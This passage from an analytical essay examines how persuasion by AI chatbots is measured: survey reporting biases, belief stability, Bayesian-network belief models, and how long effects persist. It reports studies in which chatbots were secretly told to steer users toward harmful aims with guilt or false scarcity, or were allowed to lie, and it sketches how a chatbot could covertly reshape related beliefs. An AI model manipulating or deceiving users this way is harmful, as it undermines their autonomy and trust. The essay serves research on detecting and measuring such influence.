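Jordan and colleagues could not establish what caused the reduction. It was concentrated among people who knew whether their answer had changed, which suggests that they remembered their earlier answer and stuck close to it. But the treatment itself affected who reported this correctly, so the comparison could be biased. Alternatively, answering the question first may make people think about the issue, which makes them harder to persuade. The earlier question would then have changed the belief itself and not just the report.

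They still recommend asking twice in most studies, because it reduced the standard error by at least 31% in every experiment. A precise estimate that is a little too low is usually closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. Politeness biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Opinions made up on the spot

These errors are all departures from b, the opinion the person holds. A more fundamental objection is that many people may have no opinion until someone asks for one.

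The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many survey answers don't report a belief the person holds. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed their answers between interviews, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If opinions had been changing gradually, answers should have differed more after four years than after two. Converse concluded that a minority had stable views and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

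Later researchers attributed much of this instability to poor questions. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder showed in 2008 that people's views look far more stable when researchers average their answers to many questions on the same subject, which is evidence against the idea that most people answer at random.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman took a position between these two in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that people have many considerations about an issue, some for and some against, and when asked for an opinion, answer from whichever few come to mind.

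Suppose the woman thinks of three considerations each time, and each has a 40% chance of favouring a basic income. Her answer is the percentage of the three that favour it. Now suppose a conversation raises the chance to 55%.

| Favourable considerations | Her answer | Chance before the conversation | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% | 9% |
| One | 33 | 43% | 33% |
| Two | 67 | 29% | 41% |
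| Three | 100 | 6% | 17% |
| Average answer | | 40 | 55 |

If she answered twice without any conversation, her second answer would be higher than her first about a third of the time. With the conversation in between, her second answer would still be lower about a fifth of the time, even though the chatbot had influenced her toward a higher one.

In Jordan and colleagues' experiments with separate groups, about 30% of answers changed between the two ratings, and in half of those cases the person said that their view had stayed about the same. This fits the idea that people assemble an answer each time, since they would then have no stored opinion to compare the new answer with. However, careless clicking would produce the same pattern.

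If the woman had no stored opinion, the conversation may have changed a disposition, meaning how she tends to answer across many occasions. Or it may have changed the mix of considerations that come to mind, which the disposition depends on. Either can serve as the state θ in a formal definition, since those definitions don't require the state to be a single stored number. Her state before the conversation would be the whole column of chances in the table, and her first answer would be one draw from it.

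This reply preserves the idea that a person holds a belief, but makes the belief harder to measure. Variation in answers that looked like noise around a true opinion is now partly a property of the person, and one answer before the conversation and one after aren't enough to measure it. Researchers can still compare average answers between randomly assigned groups, because the averages reflect how people in each group tend to answer.

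The disposition also depends on how the question is worded. In a classic experiment that Jordan and colleagues repeated, support for spending was 17 to 20 points higher when it was described as "assistance to the poor" than as "welfare". It would be odd to call one answer the real belief and the other an error, because the two phrases may simply bring different considerations to mind. Anyone who treats the disposition as the belief therefore has to say which circumstances matter. For a chatbot trying to win votes, that would be the polling booth rather than a survey after the chat.

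Zaller and Feldman's account also suggests how a chatbot could exploit limited attention. It could raise the woman's average answer by repeatedly mentioning hungry children, even though she already knew about them and had taken them into account. A reasoner with unlimited attention would already have every consideration in mind, so the reminder wouldn't change their answer. The reconstructed definition identifies manipulation by this kind of difference between her answer and that reasoner's. A survey taken straight after the chat can't distinguish the effect of the reminder from that of learning something new or changing her mind about whether a consideration counts in favour, because either would move her towards 55.

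### A chatbot with a hidden aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tried to measure covert influence in everyday advice. Each of 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain chose a realistic question about a subject such as money, health or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o, and then rated the statement again.

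In four of the six groups, the chatbot had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful or prosocial aim. The harmful aims included making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot and encouraging unnecessary spending. The matching prosocial aims were to encourage contact with other people and to point out cheaper options. Half of these chatbots used a profile of the participant. For each message, the software gave the chatbot three manipulative tactics, such as guilt or false scarcity, and the chatbot could use one or none. The two control groups discussed their questions with an assistant that gave balanced pros and cons.

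This design should reduce some of the reporting shifts. People who think they are getting advice about a budget have less idea what the researchers hope to find, and the control groups had similar conversations. To limit priming, where a recent topic or phrase affects the next answer, Shen and colleagues used distractor questions, written reflections and several measures after the chat. However, the reflections came after the second rating, so they could help reveal priming in that rating but not prevent it. The rating also combined two questions, since the top of the scale meant both "strongly agree" and "definitely true".

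In the four groups where the AI had a hidden aim, beliefs moved towards it by an average of 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 points in the control groups, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Harmful aims produced shifts of about 10 points, with or without a profile, and prosocial aims produced almost none. Shen and colleagues suggest that people already accepted many of the prosocial statements, which left less room to move. The results for the separate groups don't quite fit the overall figure of 5.8 points, because four groups of similar size with those averages would give a combined shift of about 4 points.

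The paper also reports that participants, including those who talked to the neutral assistant, changed their beliefs by an average of 15.8 points (15.7 in another passage). This is an absolute change, so a rise of 20 and a fall of 20 each count as 20 points. The standardised effect within participants was only 0.148. This kind of figure is normally the average shift, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, divided by the standard deviation of the shifts. The standard deviation was about 22 points, so the average signed shift would have been about 3.3 points.

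Both figures can be correct, because noise cancels out of a signed average and accumulates in an absolute one. If shifts follow a bell curve with an average of zero and standard deviation σ,

average absolute shift = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

With a standard deviation of 22 points, the average absolute change would be 17.6 points even if nobody had been influenced. Adding a real shift of 5.8 points to everyone would raise it only to 18.2. The reported average of 15.8 is lower than both, probably because many people's answers barely changed and a few changed a lot. That average is therefore not evidence that the chatbots typically changed beliefs by 16 points.

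Some of the variation may be real rather than noise, since a balanced conversation can really change people's beliefs in opposite directions. But individual shifts varied about as much in the control groups (a standard deviation of 22.05 points) as in the groups with a hidden aim (22.11). To find out how much absolute change is due to conversation, researchers would need another group that answered twice without discussing the subject.

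The choice of measure also affects the paper's conclusion that detecting manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks. Shen and colleagues applied nine existing ratings of deceptive or manipulative language to the conversations, and only one was significantly related to the size of the absolute change. The conclusion may well be true, but if much of the absolute change is noise, even a perfect detector of manipulation would predict it poorly.

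Other researchers have already built on these results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies warnings about manipulative tactics. It uses a version of the chatbot with harmful aims, partly to protect users from the worst cases, and notes that such aims produced the largest belief shifts. Those shifts are signed, meaning they record direction as well as size, which makes them the better basis for choosing that version. Some of their size, however, may come from beliefs having more room to move.

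### Getting closer to what people think

The simplest improvement is to ask several questions about the same subject and average the answers, which reduces random noise but not a bias that all the answers share. If each answer contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the noise in the average of four answers has a standard deviation of 5 points. But if politeness adds 3 points to every answer, it also adds 3 points to the average.

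Researchers need to change a study's design to deal with shifts in what people report that don't reflect shifts in what they believe. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects. In a chatbot study, researchers could hide the important question among unrelated ones, or give the control group an equally engaging conversation with an equally friendly chatbot. They could also ask some randomly chosen participants for a rating only after the conversation, which would show how much asking beforehand affects the result.

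Researchers can also check a person's answer against the transcript. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on conversations from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as gullible, and one told it that it took anything written down as the truth. If someone like that then moved the slider 20 points towards the chatbot's position, researchers would have reason to suspect politeness. They would have more reason to think someone had changed their mind if that person repeated the chatbot's evidence in their own words.

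A later survey, preferably one that doesn't mention the chatbot, gives the effects of politeness and passing reminders time to fade. Real changes of mind can fade too, so a smaller effect a month later doesn't show that the first answers were insincere. Paying people for accuracy, using the scoring rules described earlier, could encourage an honest forecast about employment, but it can't be applied to the woman's answer of 55.

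## Whether one number can describe a belief

Suppose two people answer the basic-income question honestly, and both put the slider at 50. One has never thought about the subject, while the other has read about it for years and finds the arguments evenly balanced. If a chatbot tells them both about some encouraging trials, the newcomer's rating will probably move a long way and the expert's hardly at all, a difference nobody could have predicted from their first ratings.

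A rating is sufficient only if the past adds nothing to it. If a_t is the rating after message t and m_{t+1} is the next message, sufficiency means that

P(a_{t+1} | a_t, m_{t+1}, everything earlier) = P(a_{t+1} | a_t, m_{t+1}).

The failure is easiest to calculate for a factual question. Suppose the newcomer and the expert both estimate that employment held up in 50% of basic-income trials. The newcomer's guess carries as much weight as two trials, one in which employment held up and one in which it didn't. The expert knows of 20 trials, and employment held up in ten of them. The chatbot then accurately reports three new trials in which employment held up.

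| | Estimate before | Weight behind it | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | 2 trials | 4 out of 5, or 80% |
| Expert | 50% | 20 trials | 13 out of 23, or 57% |

Both people reasoned well. A transition function T that used only the starting estimate would predict 68%, the average of the two results, for both of them, and would be wrong by about 12 points each time. Adding the number of trials to the state would fix this, because the estimate and the number of trials together contain everything from the past that affects the next estimate. Attitudes have no such count, so researchers have to find out what else belongs in the state.

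One way to test whether a single number can describe a belief is to check whether earlier ratings help predict the next one when the latest is already known. But earlier ratings can also help because ratings are noisy. Suppose nobody's attitude ever changes, and a quarter of the variance in ratings is momentary noise. The best forecast of a third rating then gives the first and second equal weight, since averaging them removes some of the noise. The first rating improves the forecast even though one number fully describes each person's attitude. A researcher who finds that earlier ratings help therefore still has to work out whether the person's state is more complicated than one number or the survey measured it badly.

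### A rating after every message

Even this rough check is impossible in most persuasion experiments, because participants give only two ratings. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, introduces a platform called PersuasionTrace that collects a rating from 0 to 100 after every message from the chatbot. OpenAI's GPT-5 argued for a statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. It kept its messages to about 300 characters and was allowed to lie. Most conversations lasted four turns.

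The study covers 255 conversations, each with a different American participant. In 106 of them, people discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Another 84 people discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid" and also rated related beliefs before and after. Of the rest, 32 debated a range of set topics in writing, 24 did so aloud, and 9 were a control group that chatted about something unrelated.

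People in the written, spoken and personal debates moved significantly further towards the chatbot's side than the control group did. But the control group had only nine people, which is very few, particularly because the chatbot always argues against a person's first rating, so regression to the mean also moves ratings towards its side.

The ratings between the first and last are more informative. Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the 84 conversations about social media into two groups by the path the ratings took. In one group, 44 people ended up an average of 4 points closer to the chatbot's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back and settled an average of 44 points closer.

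The algorithm would have produced two groups from any set of paths, even one in which the amount of movement varied smoothly from none to a great deal. Moore and colleagues accept that the total amount of movement largely drives the split. People who began with higher ratings were more likely to be in the group that moved, which may only mean that their ratings had more room to fall. So the data don't establish that there are two kinds of people.

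The drift back is a more direct problem for sufficiency. Suppose two people both rate the statement at 60 after the first message, but one started at 60 and the other dropped from 90. If people who have moved sharply tend to drift back, the second person's next rating is likely to be higher than the first person's, even if they read the same message. A researcher who knew only that both were at 60 would miss this. The second person may have thought of objections once the surprise wore off, or may have corrected herself after going further than she meant to.

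Testing this properly would require many people who have the same rating but different histories and who then receive the same message. This rarely happens in free conversations, because the chatbot adapts to each person, so two people with different histories usually hear different arguments next. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people discussed controversial topics, some of them with a chatbot. The participants' opinions barely changed on average, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. An experimenter could get around this adaptation by letting the chatbot talk freely for three turns and then sending everyone an identical fourth message.

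### Whether asking changes the answer

In a four-turn PersuasionTrace conversation, a participant answers the same question six times in about ten minutes. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. In survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues, asking a single question beforehand reduced the measured effects by a fifth. Asking five more could distort the results further, or could make little difference once people have committed to an answer. The repeated questions might even be why participants' answers settle towards the end of the conversation.

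Asking for ratings frequently could also change the conversation. Someone who lowers her rating from 70 to 55 has to notice that she is giving way, and may argue harder in her next reply. The chatbot would then be responding to a more combative person.

Researchers could measure the total disturbance by asking half the participants after every message and the other half only at the end. They could also avoid repeated questions by ending conversations at different points. With 400 people, 100 could give their second and last rating after the first message, another 100 after the second, and so on. The four averages would show the typical path, but not any individual's path. Sufficiency concerns whether a person's earlier ratings help to predict their next one, so testing it requires repeated ratings from the same person, which are also the most likely to disturb the belief being measured.

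### A belief as a small network

Moore and colleagues also built a richer model of the person, using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of claims, each with a probability, joined by links that specify how the probability of one claim depends on the others. For example, someone who becomes more confident that short videos reduce attention spans should also become more confident that social media are making people stupid. They built 27 networks, one for each debate topic, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs.

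In a simulated conversation, each message from the persuader changes the network in three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It estimates how far each claim supports the persuader's side (p, from 0 to 1), how relevant it is to each belief or link (r, from 0 to 1), and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. The program converts these scores into a likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds of the relevant belief by it, and recalculates the rest of the network. If the claim concerns a link between two beliefs, the program applies the ratio only to the cases in which the first belief is true, which changes the strength of the link.
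3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply, using the updated beliefs.

For a claim that supports the persuader's side, the likelihood ratio is

LR = 1 + (φ/3) × r × 2(p − 0.5),

where φ is the claim's force for this particular person. Some simulated people respond to logic, others to emotion or authority. A claim that works against the persuader lowers the odds in the same way.

Suppose the persuader argues that social media are making people stupid and cites a study on attention spans. If φ is 1.5, r is 0.8 and p is 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.32. A person who was undecided about whether attention spans are falling raises her probability that they are from 0.5 to 0.57. Suppose she would give the main statement a probability of 0.8 if she were sure that attention spans are falling and 0.3 if she were sure that they are not. Her probability for the main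 statement then rises from 0.55 to 0.58.

The network's arithmetic is Bayesian, but its likelihood ratio comes from a language model's judgement of the message, not from how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. For a simulated person who responds to emotion, a sad story counts as evidence. The network may therefore describe how people actually change their minds (the transition function T), but it cannot supply θ_ideal, the state that a good reasoner would reach.

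Moore and colleagues compared the network with two simpler simulations. A language model played the person in both, but it was given a description of the network in only one. The table shows their results converted to a 100-point scale.

| | Network | Language model shown the network | Language model alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score | 81.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Average error in predicting real people | 14.3 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
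| Difference between arguing for and against | 7.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 | – |
| Extra movement when the persuader only repeats itself | −6.9 | +9.8 | +7.6 | – |

The human-likeness scores come from another language model, GPT-5.4, which read the conversations and ratings. They look impressive, but they show only that GPT-5.4 scored the network's behaviour as human-like.

The prediction test uses data from the 84 people who rated related beliefs. Each simulation started from a real person's beliefs, and the researchers compared its final beliefs with those of a real person who had started with similar ones. The network did best by about a quarter of a point, which Moore and colleagues treat as a pilot result. The last column shows the error from using one person to predict another who had started with similar beliefs, which was about 15 points even with several beliefs on record. Some of that error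 must be noise, and the researchers matched people using only three broad bands for each belief, but the result gives little reason to think that a few extra ratings make the state sufficient.

The last two rows concern faults that a simulated person might have. For example, one simulated participant rated the idea that governments should have the right to censor the internet at about 3 out of 100. GPT-5's arguments barely changed that rating, but a persuader that only repeated that the statement was true or false raised it to 92. Real people presumably resist repetition better, but this test included no human participants.

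Such faults can change which chatbot seems most persuasive. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself came first with one of the two simpler simulations, second with the other, and last with the network. A developer who trained a chatbot on one of the simpler simulations would misjudge how people respond to it, and so which messages influence them.

### Confidence and direction

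In the trial example, the newcomer and the expert had different amounts of evidence for their estimates. Researchers can get some idea of this difference by asking people how confident they are. Confidence is separate from the position on the slider, since someone can be certain that a policy deserves moderate support.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people on issues such as housing and immigration. GPT-4 tried to strengthen each person's stated view, tried to weaken it, or talked about something non-political. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, and the effect was still present up to 21 days later. The experiment found no evidence that GPT-4 could strengthen anyone's view, perhaps partly because of a ceiling effect.

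A loss of confidence may not show up in the agreement rating. Suppose the woman at 40 is sure of her view before a conversation and unsure afterwards, but still answers 40, so her belief shift is zero. If she is now as easy to move as the newcomer, the chatbot's next message will have a much larger effect on her, and the system has more to gain from her than before. In the formal definition, this is a rise in V(θ).

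Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tried to separate a person's stance from the strength of the belief. In their study, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, before and after seeing an AI-written response. Participants could not choose 50, so every rating fell on one side of the midpoint. The side gave the person's stance, and the distance from the midpoint gave the strength of the belief. Someone who moves from 45 to 55 has therefore changed stance, even though the rating shifted by only 10 points. A move from 60 to 90 is three times as large but leaves the stance the same.

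The two measures gave different answers about which style of response was most effective. Detailed responses in a neutral tone produced the largest changes overall. Responses that sounded very confident also shifted ratings, but were less effective at getting people to change sides. Across all the responses:

- 21.0% of ratings crossed to the AI's side.
- 28.7% became stronger on a side the person already shared with the AI.
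- 9.0% became weaker without crossing over.
- 22.1% stayed the same.
- 19.3% moved away from the AI's position.

The last figure fell to 12.2% when the researchers used the position participants thought the AI had taken. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore misunderstanding, which a before-and-after rating can't reveal.

This method still relies on a single slider, so it can't separate confidence from moderation. For a factual claim, an answer close to 50 means the person is unsure. For an opinion, 60 could come from someone who leans weakly towards a policy or someone who firmly believes it deserves qualified support. The woman who is sure of her 40 and the one who is unsure of hers would both have a belief strength of 10.

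Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked about confidence separately in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*. Participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions in Hebrew and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. In the main experiment, 50 of the 200 participants then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging app Telegram. These 50 participants changed 19.2% of their answers, and their average confidence rose.

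The two experiments compared different things, so this result may not contradict the finding that chatbots only weaken attitudes. Havin and Kleinman's experiment had no group that answered twice without discussing the questions or reading about them, so people may have become more confident just from thinking about the questions for longer. The chatbot's opinion was also chosen at random and sometimes matched the participant's. The experiment with 1,968 people is better evidence of what the chatbot caused, because its control group also had a conversation.

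Averaging confidence also misses changes of answer. Someone who goes from "no" with a confidence of 7 to "yes" with a confidence of 8 gains one point, the same as someone whose confidence in "no" rises from 7 to 8. If "no" answers count as negative, the first person moves from −7 to +8, a shift of 15, and the second from −7 to −8. Researchers therefore need to record both the answer and the confidence, and analyse them together.

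### The beliefs around the target

Conversations can also change beliefs that nobody set out to change. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue with 2,190 people, each about a conspiracy theory that person believed. Belief in the theory discussed fell by about 20%, and belief in unrelated conspiracy theories fell too. A study that measured only the theory discussed would have understated the chatbot's influence.

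The effect of changing a belief also depends on its place in the network. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used language models to identify the factual belief that people considered central to their attitude on an issue. Participants then read a factual argument against that belief, an argument against another relevant belief they had not mentioned, or unrelated material. Both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, but arguments against the central belief changed attitudes more. In *Change Beliefs, Change Opinions?*, an episode of Andy Luttrell's podcast, the political scientist Yamil Velez similarly says that people update their beliefs readily, but only some of those updates change their opinions.

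A simple model of this adds up the effects of separate beliefs:

change in attitude = Σ weight × change in credence,

where the weight is how many points the attitude would change if the person went from certain that a claim is false to certain that it is true. Suppose the woman's worry about employment has a weight of −10 and her worry about a large tax rise has a weight of −50. Lowering her credence in either from 0.7 to 0.5 is an equal change of belief. The first raises her attitude by 2 points and the second by 10.

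In the same model, a chatbot could change her beliefs substantially without changing her rating. Suppose it convinces her that a tax rise is less likely, which adds 10 points, but also raises from 0.2 to 0.4 her credence that the government would abolish existing benefits. If that worry also has a weight of −50, it subtracts 10 points, and she still answers 40. A week later, she reads that existing benefits are safe, and her credence in their abolition drops to zero. Her rating rises to 60, whereas the same news would have raised it only to 50 before the conversation. An operator who knew that the news was coming could therefore have used the chatbot to increase its effect on her without changing her rating during the conversation.

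A chatbot could also change how she interprets evidence. Freeborn (2026) explains in *Change My View* that the same evidence can drive two rational people further apart if they start with different background assumptions. Suppose two people are undecided about whether a basic income is affordable, and a newspaper reports that it is. One thinks the newspaper is right about such things 80% of the time, and the other thinks it is wrong 80% of the time. The first person's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.2. A chatbot that discussed only the newspaper's reliability could therefore leave someone's credence at 0.5 and still determine which way the next report will move it.

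Trust in the chatbot is also part of the state, and Wardle and colleagues point out that most persuasion experiments do not measure it beforehand.

### The cost of a richer state

Each addition makes the state harder to measure. A complete description of five true-or-false claims takes 31 numbers, because there are 32 possible combinations and their probabilities must add up to 1. Ten claims take 1,023. A network needs fewer because it leaves out most of the possible links. If four independent beliefs all affect a fifth, 20 probabilities are enough, but that is still more than most people would be willing to give before and after a chat. The theory in *Networks of beliefs* also includes the beliefs of the people around them, which would make the list longer.

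Moore and colleagues avoided most of these questions by having language models propose the supporting beliefs and estimate how they fit together. This is quick, but it produces a model's estimate of how a typical person thinks. They acknowledge that the beliefs that matter on a given topic may differ greatly between people. A conversation can also change the strength of the links between a simulated person's beliefs, but it can't create a link, remove one or reverse its direction. A chatbot would create a link, for example, if it convinced the woman that a basic income would affect crime, which she had never connected with the policy.

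Extra questions also influence the person more. Asking about taxes, employment and existing benefits before a conversation brings all three to mind, and she may then raise them with the chatbot or give them more weight in her next answer. Researchers need far more participants too, because few people will share the same combination of answers. Even when each belief was grouped into three broad bands, 8 of the 84 people in the social media conversations had no match.

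Describing a belief with more numbers also makes the definition of manipulation harder to apply. With eight numbers instead of one, someone has to work out the value an ideal reasoner would have reached for each, and almost everyone will differ from at least one of those values after any conversation. The condition θ₁ ≠ θ_ideal would then rule out hardly anything, and whether a system counted as manipulative would depend almost entirely on whether it gained.

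However, the state needs to include only what affects a person's response to the system's next messages and her choices that benefit the system. For a chatbot promoting a basic income, a reasonable attempt might include her attitude toward the policy, her confidence in that attitude, and her credence in the two or three claims she considers most important. Asking her to name those claims avoids many questions about things that don't matter to her. But different people's states would then contain different beliefs. One person's might include a credence about taxes and another's a credence about dependence on the government, and researchers could estimate a single transition function only if they decided that the two play the same role in the model.

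## How long changes last and whether they build up in ordinary use

If the woman at 55 will vote on a basic income in three months, a campaign cares about her view at the vote, which a rating taken a minute after the conversation doesn't measure. Persistence, the fourth requirement, is the share of an immediate persuasive effect that remains at a later measurement. It also helps determine whether small effects can build up, since the next conversation can't add to an effect that has already disappeared.

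### Measuring persistence

Researchers calculate persistence by dividing one persuasive effect by another:

persistence = later effect / immediate effect.

Suppose the persuaded group averages 52 immediately after the conversations and 49 a month later, while the control group averages 43 both times. The effect has fallen from 9 points to 6, so persistence is 67%.

An effect can also shrink when nobody in the persuaded group changes back. Suppose a television documentary raises the control group's average from 43 to 49, while the persuaded group stays at 52 because the chatbot had already given its members the same arguments. The difference falls from 9 points to 3. Three points is the right figure for a formal model, which compares a person's state with what it would have been without the system, but the drop doesn't mean that people forgot the conversation.

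People who skip the later survey can also distort estimates of persistence. Suppose a conversation permanently moves half the participants by 20 points and has no effect on the rest, so the average change is 10 points. If 80% of the people who moved answer the later survey but only 40% of the others do, the later average is 13.3 points, and persistence appears to be 133%. Researchers can avoid this error by calculating both the initial and later averages from only the people who answered the later survey. The result still describes only those people, and the others may have returned to their old views.

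Small studies often report that an effect "persisted" because they found no significant decline, which is weak evidence of persistence if the estimate is imprecise. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), an experiment with 400 participants, conversations with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The reported persistence after 14 days was 102%, but the confidence interval for the change since the conversation included a loss of about half the effect.

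*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) followed people for two weeks after they talked to a chatbot that favoured either moral rules or good consequences. The shift towards rules had declined significantly (p = 0.017), but the shift towards consequences had not (p = 0.116). With only about 60 people in each group, similar declines could easily fall on different sides of the significance threshold, so this doesn't show that one shift lasted longer than the other.

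A test of persistence can also be too strict. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) tested whether support declined less over two weeks after each intervention than after a neutral conversation. An intervention that kept exactly the same lead over the neutral group would fail this test, although its persistence would be 100%.

### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

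The best-known evidence of lasting change comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The model then tried to refute the participant's evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group talked to the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.

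In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuaded group than in the control group. The researchers contacted these participants again after 10 days and two months. At two months, belief had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since the end of the conversation (95% confidence interval −2.24 to 2.31), so nearly all of the effect remained. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, three quarters of its immediate size.

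The effect on other conspiracy theories lasted too. For theories that participants had initially rated above 50 but did not discuss, belief fell immediately by 9.4 points in the persuaded group and 3.3 in the control group. The control group's fall was probably regression to the mean, since the analysis included only theories with high first ratings. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points at first and 5.3 points after two months.

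In June 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the paper's data. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis used different screening criteria from those in the manuscript, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public data set. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected data set, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. It reduces the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044, and the researchers still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop was still present two months later.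 The more detailed figures here come from the original analysis, so the corrected values may differ slightly.

A conversation can also change how people respond to later events, an effect that repeating the original question would miss. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, a chatbot talked to people who believed conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Two months later, after a second attempt on his life, these people were half as likely as the control group to believe conspiracy theories about the new event.

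### Political attitudes after one month and ten months

Effects on political attitudes have faded much more. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained one month later.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone from their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The confidence interval for the later effect ran from 0.4 to 3.3 points, roughly 3% to 26% of the immediate effect. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero. In the experiment on charitable giving, the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later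 and detected no effect of the earlier persuasion on how much they donated.

The follow-up was not preregistered, but people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to humans. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please researchers. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but either could still explain the 11 points that disappeared.

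A University of Waterloo thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), had GPT-3.5 argue about free trade and a legal market in kidneys, using four kinds of argument. Most of the attitude changes were still present after one week. After seven weeks, only arguments told as stories still had an effect, although the combined change across all four kinds was detectable at 18 weeks. People who remembered the conversation vividly had changed their attitudes more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference. People can apparently keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, so a lasting change isn't necessarily well reasoned.

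Changes in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because the chatbot refuted specific evidence that people had been relying on, and few of them then looked for more. By contrast, supporters and opponents of a government policy will keep hearing arguments about it from other people. To test this directly, researchers could have the same chatbot argue with the same participants about both kinds of belief, then follow up with them later.

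### The shape of the decline

Suppose 40% of an effect remains after 30 days. If the effect declines exponentially, it loses the same proportion every day, and the share remaining after t days is

share = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half of what is left. Solving for h gives 30 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 23 days.

But measurements taken immediately and a month later are equally consistent with an effect that drops quickly and then levels off above zero. In the last column of this table, 40% of the effect is permanent and the rest halves every two days.

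| Days after the conversation | Steady exponential decline | Quick drop to a lasting remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81% | 45% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 90 | 6% | 40% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 40% |

If the woman votes after 90 days, an initial 10-point effect would have shrunk to 0.6 points if it declined steadily, or to 4 points if part of it lasted.

The existing follow-ups fit neither column well. If the effect Hackenburg and colleagues measured had declined steadily with a half-life of 23 days, about a thousandth of a point would have remained after ten months. If 40% had been permanent, about 5 points would have remained. They found 1.9 points, which suggests that an effect fades quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. This comparison is loose because the 40% comes from different chatbots and political issues.

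Repeated measurements of the same people would be better evidence. Velez and colleagues collected some before their main experiment on basic income. They paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot for about a week. The chatbot either argued that social media are good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The researchers then repeatedly asked participants the same five questions over the following nine weeks.

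| Time since the first measurement | Effect (standard deviations) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| During the test | 0.173 | 100% |
| 3 weeks | 0.101 | 58% |
| 5 weeks | 0.062 | 36% |
| 6 weeks | 0.067 | 39% |
| 7 weeks | 0.083 | 48% |
| 8 weeks | 0.060 | 35% |
| 9 weeks | 0.027 | 16% |

(The first effect is 0.168 when the researchers standardise it on both groups instead of only the balanced one.) These figures fit a steady decline with a half-life of about four weeks, but they also fit a drop to about 40% of the first effect that then lasts. Each later effect has a standard error of about 0.04, so chance alone could easily move the share remaining by 25 percentage points. The sample of more than 2,300 people who answered every time was too small to identify the shape of the decline.

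### Why a long-horizon model needs the shape

The shape matters a great deal if a system can talk to the same person again, but little if it has only one conversation and needs an answer the same day.

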